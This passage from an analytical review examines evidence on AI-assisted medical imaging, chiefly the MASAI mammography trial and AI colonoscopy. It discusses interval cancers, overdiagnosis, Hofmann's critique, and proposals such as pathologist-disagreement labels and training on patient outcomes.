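The balance between invasive and in situ cancers also changed during the trial. Subtracting the 2023 counts from the final ones gives the results for roughly the last 26,000 women. Among them, the AI group had 34 more invasive cancers than the control group but only one more in situ cancer. The change may be due to chance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the software and come to trust it more.

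Two earlier studies, one Swedish and one Hungarian, used AI differently from MASAI and found only 4–5% more cancers than double reading without AI. Hernström and colleagues attribute the difference to other software and to how much of the AI's information radiologists saw while reading. If they are right, MASAI's results depended on how the radiologists worked as much as on the program. The radiologists didn't follow the software blindly, since they recalled only 39% of the women it placed in the highest risk category. A hospital that buys Transpara but organises the reading differently can't assume it will get MASAI's results.

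### What the interval cancers show

If the AI group had fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, some of the 76 additional cancers must have been about to cause symptoms, so not all of them were overdiagnosed. Finding only indolent cancers would not have changed the number of interval cancers.

The AI group had fewer interval cancers than the control group, about 82 against 93 based on the rates. Gommers and colleagues also report fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group (75 against 89), fewer that were larger than 20 millimetres (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59).

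Still, 11 fewer interval cancers among some 53,000 women could easily be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse than standard reading, and it did. The plausible range for the true difference runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, quotes Gommers and colleagues as saying that the study "was not powered to show superiority". ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half* nonetheless reports "12 per cent fewer aggressive cancers" as a settled finding. The 12% is the difference in interval cancers of every kind, which wasn't statistically significant.

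Even a large and certain drop in interval cancers would not measure overdiagnosis. An overdiagnosed cancer never causes symptoms, so leaving it undetected wouldn't produce an interval cancer. If the observed difference is real and 11 of the 76 additional cancers would have caused symptoms within two years, the other 65 might have done so later or never. The number of interval cancers would be the same either way.

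The breakdown by type is less reassuring than the total. Subtracting the invasive interval cancers from the estimated totals leaves about seven in situ interval cancers in the AI group and four in the control group. Radiologists using AI therefore found more in situ cancers at screening, but there was no sign of fewer afterwards. ScienceBlog points this out and adds that the same is true of luminal A cancers, the invasive subtype with the best outlook, of which screening with AI found 21% more. (It also says that some of the additional DCIS was low-grade, which the 2025 counts contradict.) Overdiagnosis would produce this pattern, but so would cancers that take more than two years to cause symptoms, and DCIS seldom causes symptoms while it remains in the ducts.

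To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to count all the cancers in both groups for many years. If AI only brings diagnoses forward, the control group should catch up as its cancers are found later. Overdiagnosis would leave a lasting surplus in the AI group. Lång and colleagues similarly wrote that later screening rounds would show whether the high rate of in situ cancers levels off.

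This comparison can hide overdiagnosis if the control group's next mammograms are also read with AI. Radiologists will then find the indolent cancers they missed the first time, and the control group's total will catch up. The surplus will disappear even though overdiagnosis now affects both groups.

MASAI therefore gives strong evidence at Fryback and Thornbury's second level (diagnostic accuracy) and some evidence that points towards the fifth (patient outcomes), but nobody yet knows whether screening with AI will reduce deaths. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, praised the trial in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) but noted that it had not evaluated long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness.

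### Polyps in the bowel

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identifies colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas with the strongest evidence that AI helps doctors spot abnormalities. In colonoscopy, the software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that might be a polyp. Doctors usually remove polyps as soon as they find them.

Wang, Berzin and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 1,058 patients in China to colonoscopy with or without such software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, the type of polyp that can turn into cancer, in 29% of patients with the software and 20% without it. Most of the additional adenomas measured five millimetres or less (185 with the software, 102 without). The difference for larger adenomas, 77 against 58, was not statistically significant. Doctors using the software also removed more than twice as many hyperplastic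 polyps, which rarely become cancer.

Some of the tiny adenomas might have become dangerous in time, and removing a polyp is much less serious than breast surgery. But patients with more polyps tend to get more follow-up colonoscopies. In 2025 an international guideline panel writing in *The BMJ* weighed this burden against a small and uncertain reduction in bowel cancer, and issued a weak recommendation against routine use of AI. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation either way that year. The trials had mostly shown a higher detection rate, which neither group considered enough to recommend routine use.

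### How often researchers measure outcomes

Most AI for medical imaging has much less evidence behind it than these two uses. Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging*, reviewed 38 studies of AI in real clinical settings. Of these, 31 (82%) reported on efficiency, such as reading time, and 13 (34%) discussed outcomes for patients. The 34% is a generous figure, because the reviewers included time to diagnosis and increased detection among patient outcomes. Hofmann would not accept a higher detection rate as an outcome, because he wants studies to test whether detecting more benefits patients. Only one of the 38 studies was randomised, and the reviewers judged it to be at high risk of bias.

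Wenderott and colleagues were looking for what helps or hinders adoption and left out studies that didn't discuss it, so their percentages are only a rough guide to the field.

Laboratory-style studies are further from measuring patient outcomes. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, Zhao, Packer and colleagues reviewed 34 studies in which doctors read the same kinds of images with and without AI. In the 23 studies they could pool, AI raised sensitivity from 67% to 79% and specificity from 82% to 87%. They had selected studies that measured accuracy, so the review can't show how rarely researchers measure anything else. The conditions were also artificial. On average, about half the cases in a study had cancer, whereas in MASAI radiologists found it in about six women per 1,000. A positive result is much less likely to indicate cancer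 in a population like MASAI's, as Hofmann's arithmetic about healthier populations shows.

The usual objection to demands like Hofmann's is that outcome trials are slow and expensive, and that the software will have changed before they finish. MASAI supports the first point. It needed about 100,000 women just to rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers, and that result was published nearly five years after the first woman enrolled. A trial large enough to detect a difference in deaths would take even longer.

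MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, which has since been updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. It did no better on interval cancers, which screening had missed, giving the top score to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% before. Judging by this update, a trial of the older version is still informative.

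Lång and colleagues stored the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run newer versions of the AI on them. This is cheap and quick, and it could show which known cancers a new version would flag, but not how radiologists would respond to the new marks or what would have happened to a woman whose cancer only the new version would have caught.

The objection about cost is weaker than it looks, at least for screening. MASAI's researchers built the trial into an existing programme, used the image archive to assign the women to groups automatically and drew on the regional cancer registry to help identify cancers. Only 172 of 106,106 women declined to take part. Fast-changing software can also stay in clinical use for a long time. American radiologists used computer-aided detection for two decades, more than long enough for a trial with patient outcomes.

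## How other authors have used and disputed these points

Few authors appear to cite Hofmann on AI, though researchers who write about imaging and screening cite him on other subjects. His former co-author Welch and the dermatologist Adewole Adamson have made the most similar argument about AI. Their opponents think AI could reduce overdiagnosis if developers train it on the right information.

### What others take from Hofmann

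*Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*, the 2026 review that warned about opportunistic imaging, defines overuse as care that brings patients little or no benefit, or carries more risk of harm than probable benefit. It takes this definition from a 2021 paper that Hofmann co-wrote. Its account of low-value imaging relies on a 2023 Norwegian study, also co-written by Hofmann, but its passage on AI cites other researchers.

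In *O princípio da precaução nas ações preventivas* ("The precautionary principle in preventive actions"), the Brazilian health researcher Tesser (2026) asks why health services hardly ever apply the precautionary principle to harms that prevention itself causes, such as overdiagnosis. Under this principle, authorities should act against a possible grave harm even while scientists are unsure of its cause or frequency. Part of Tesser's answer is Hofmann's account of medicine's "moral expansion", in which doctors' duties have spread from people who are suffering now to people who might suffer later.

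Tesser also takes up Hofmann's reasons for giving present suffering priority, which are that doctors are less certain about the future than about the present, and that illness and pain are better defined than health and happiness. But Tesser then gives a blunter rule that if a serious dispute about grave harm persists, health services should not introduce a new preventive measure and should stop recommending one already in use.

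Tesser writes about prevention in general. Applied to AI-assisted reading, his rule could keep the software out of routine screening for as long as researchers disagree about the additional in situ cancers it finds. Hofmann also wants proof of benefit before routine use, but he accepts some overdiagnosis in a screening programme that works.

### Labels that pathologists disagree about

In *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, a short article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Adamson and Welch (2019) spell out an argument about training labels that Hofmann leaves implicit. Pathologists assign the labels "cancer" and "not cancer", and they sometimes disagree about the same biopsy, especially when the lesion is small and early.

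A second difficulty is closer to Hofmann's. A pathologist sees a piece of tissue from a single day, but Healthcare IT News quotes Adamson and Welch as writing that doctors are interested in "a dynamic process", a tumour destined to cause symptoms.

After Google Health reported that its software was better than radiologists at finding breast cancer on mammograms, *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment* (Miami Herald, 2020) explained the consequences to a general audience. According to the article, software that detects subtler abnormalities will lead to more biopsies. Pathologists will then have to judge subtler irregularities, some of which will meet the definition of cancer without being dangerous.

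Adamson and Welch also argue that doctors may order more examinations because AI makes reading them faster and cheaper, as Riboldi (2020) reports in *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis*. This step in the argument comes least directly from Hofmann, and it assumes that AI saves work. AI did save work in MASAI, but Carriero, D'Argenzio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imaging Overuse*, point to evidence that it can also create work, because hospitals have to validate it, connect it to their systems and process its output.

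Adamson and Welch propose a third label as a remedy. A diverse panel of pathologists would examine all the biopsies behind the training images and sort them into three groups: those they all agree are cancer, those they all agree are not, and those they disagree about. A program trained this way could flag for a doctor a lesion that resembles those pathologists disagree about. The doctor and patient might then choose a less invasive treatment. Adamson and Welch add that such a patient should be more optimistic than one whose cancer is obvious to everybody.

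No trial has tested this proposal, and the middle group would need a careful definition. Suppose each pathologist, judging independently, has a 90% chance of calling a certain kind of lesion cancer. A panel of three would disagree on 27% of such lesions, and a panel of ten on 65%. The same lesion could therefore move from "cancer" to "uncertain" because the developers used a larger panel.

Hofmann's argument implies a more basic limit on the third label, which would help with overdiagnosis only to the extent that the lesions pathologists disagree about are also the harmless ones. Pathologists disagree about what the tissue is now, while Hofmann is mainly concerned with what it will do later. They could all agree that a man has low-grade prostate cancer without knowing whether it will ever harm him. It is plausible that the disputed lesions are also the harmless ones, and researchers could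 test this by following patients in the middle group. Adamson and Welch themselves expect the category to help researchers learn how early cancers develop.

A cautious label would not remove all the harm either. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*, a 2025 review, notes that monitoring a lesion often ends in treatment anyway.

Vogt and colleagues raised a related concern in *How precision medicine and screening with big data could increase overdiagnosis*, a 2019 analysis for *The BMJ*. Their subject was broader than image reading and relates to the many new biomarkers that Hofmann expected from AI, Big Data and omics.

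### Pressure to agree with the software

Hofmann worries that radiologists will rely too much on AI, and experiments described in *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* suggest why they might. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the software when it wrongly rated a mammogram as more suspicious. Bernstein and colleagues found that radiologists made more errors when the AI was wrong, but the effect was smaller if they believed the AI's result would be deleted from the patient's file. In a later study with invented cases, participants judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality more harshly if AI had detected it.

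So a radiologist who thinks a mark is trivial has a legal reason to recall the patient anyway. Hofmann explains overuse partly by doctors' fear of missing something, and a stored record of what the software flagged gives them a new reason for that fear. These experiments were about mistakes, so they bear directly on false positives. They would also bear on overdiagnosis if radiologists became equally reluctant to ignore small but real lesions. In MASAI, at least, radiologists still recalled fewer than half of the women in the software's highest risk category.

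Jensen and Bjerring (2026), in *Between Theoretical and Empirical Ethics of Healthcare Artificial Intelligence*, describe Danish breast screening in which AI is the first reader and the human second reader cannot overrule it alone. They defend this as ethically acceptable in that setting. They focus on how much authority to give software, but a rule like this would also make it harder for one sceptical radiologist to dismiss a finding.

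### Could AI reduce the harm?

The case for AI as a remedy starts from the harm that screening already does to many people without it. Wang and colleagues report that nearly half of American women screened for ten years get at least one false positive. They cite an estimate that false-positive mammograms cost the United States $2.8 billion a year and overdiagnosis $1.2 billion. On those figures, software would be well worth having even if it reduced only false positives.

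Their most concrete proposal is to use AI to decide who needs a biopsy. Radiologists grade breast findings on a scale called BI-RADS, where category 4A means a 2% to 10% chance of cancer. Such findings usually lead to a biopsy. Of 2,433 biopsied cases at one hospital, 44.5% were in this category, and only about 9% of those were malignant.

Wang and colleagues describe a program called iBRISK that sorts lesions by risk. Biopsies found cancer in 86% of cases in the highest-risk tenth and 0.16% in the lowest-risk tenth. Using its thresholds could avoid about half of unnecessary biopsies without missing more cancers. In tests of a program for breast ultrasound, false positives fell by 37% and biopsy recommendations by 28%, with no loss of sensitivity.

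These are good results for women who don't have cancer. They have little bearing on women with indolent cancer, because a program that avoids biopsies without missing cancers must still find the indolent ones. Wang and colleagues make clear that their review isn't about indolent cancer. They use "over-detection" for findings that prove benign, which are false positives, whereas Gram, Brodersen and colleagues used almost the same word for disease that would have done no harm.

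Denmark's screening programme shows how false positives can fall without a matching fall in overdiagnosis. Wang and colleagues report that with AI-assisted reading, the false positive rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens. That is about eight fewer false positives and one more cancer for every 1,000 women screened. The share of tumours measuring a centimetre or less rose from 36.6% to 44.9%. If those percentages cover all the cancers found, these small tumours account for nearly all of the increase. Finding them may have spared some women a dangerous cancer and led to overdiagnosis in others. The number overdiagnosed can't be worked out from the fall in false positives.

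AI could also estimate each woman's future risk, so that those at low risk are screened less often. In one retrospective analysis of more than 120,000 mammograms, the 10% of women with the highest scores had 86.8% of the cancers, and the 70% with the lowest had 4.4%. Screening the low-risk group less often would spare many women a false alarm. But it could prevent at most 4.4% of the cancer diagnoses, harmless or otherwise, because the other cancers are in women whose screening would not change. Because overdiagnosed cancers are also real cancers, a program that predicts cancer will tend to place women who have them in the high-risk groups.

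It therefore matters which cancers a program predicts. Wang and colleagues report that Mirai, a well-known risk model, is particularly good at predicting low- and intermediate-grade cancers. From Hofmann's point of view, it would be better to predict high-grade cancers well, since they are generally more dangerous. Vachon and colleagues chose a better target by predicting which women would have advanced cancer two to five and a half years after a normal mammogram. Adding AI scores to breast density raised the model's accuracy from 0.624 to 0.679, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means the model gave a woman who would develop advanced cancer a higher score than a woman who would not about 68% of the time. That is useful for planning screening but much too weak to justify telling a particular woman that she can ignore a tumour.

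### Training on what happens to patients

Pedersen, Verspoor and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for clinical decision support in neurology*, answer Hofmann most directly. They accept that more sensitive tests can cause overdiagnosis, citing the Korean thyroid epidemic as an example. To avoid this, they propose training AI on patient outcomes instead of diagnoses. The program would then predict what patients want to know, such as whether they will have another seizure or whether a drug will work for them.

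Pedersen and colleagues write that this "avoids" the problem, but they cite no trial of such a tool. They also say that clinical AI often lacks enough data with good outcome labels. Still, the idea is sound, and it suits some areas of neurology well, such as epilepsy, where doctors can record whether a patient has another seizure.

Training a program on patient outcomes suits their own thyroid example much less. After surgery, a patient whose tumour was harmless and a patient whose life the operation saved are both alive and well, so a program trained on their outcomes could not identify which of them had needed it. Researchers would need outcomes from untreated patients, who are scarce for most cancers.

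Hofmann would have little reason to object to the aim, since he also wants outcomes that reflect suffering and function, but he would presumably ask for proof. In *Artificial intelligence*, Hofmann (2024) argues that health services should adopt AI because it is demonstrably useful. For a prognostic tool, a convincing demonstration would be a trial in which patients with low predicted risk received less treatment and did no worse.

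Potrebny (2026), in *KI i helsetjenesten* ("AI in the health service"), argues that people should compare medical advice from AI with health care as it is, mistakes included. His article, published on Forskersonen over a month before Hofmann's "Man against machine", responded to a news report about unreliable chatbots, not to Hofmann. A defender of AI might make a similar argument against Hofmann, saying that he asks more of software than of radiologists, who also overdiagnose. The point is fair, but a randomised trial like MASAI already compares AI with existing practice, because radiologists read the control group's images in the usual way.

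### When the prediction is right

In *When Medical AI Works Well* (2026), an essay for the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, the philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín argues that public debate concentrates too much on AI that fails. Accurate predictions can also be a burden, because they can turn someone who feels healthy into a "patient-in-waiting" with more tests and appointments. Patients and doctors find it hard not to act on a known risk, since patients feel irresponsible if they decline a test and doctors feel negligent if they don't order one.

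*Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* describes a healthy woman of 55 whose routine mammogram is reported as "Negative, but high risk of breast cancer". No blood test would warn her when a tumour appears, so her doctor will probably order additional or more frequent scans. Saba and d'Aloja (2025), in *Predictive techniques in medical imaging*, also name overdiagnosis as a risk of prediction, along with alert fatigue, in which doctors see so many warnings that they stop paying attention.

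This resembles Hofmann's imperative of possibility and is a serious objection to the hope that prediction alone will solve the problem. But it applies mainly to people who learn that their risk is high. Someone whose doctor is already monitoring a small tumour might stop having tests after a reassuring prediction, if patient and doctor both trusted it enough.
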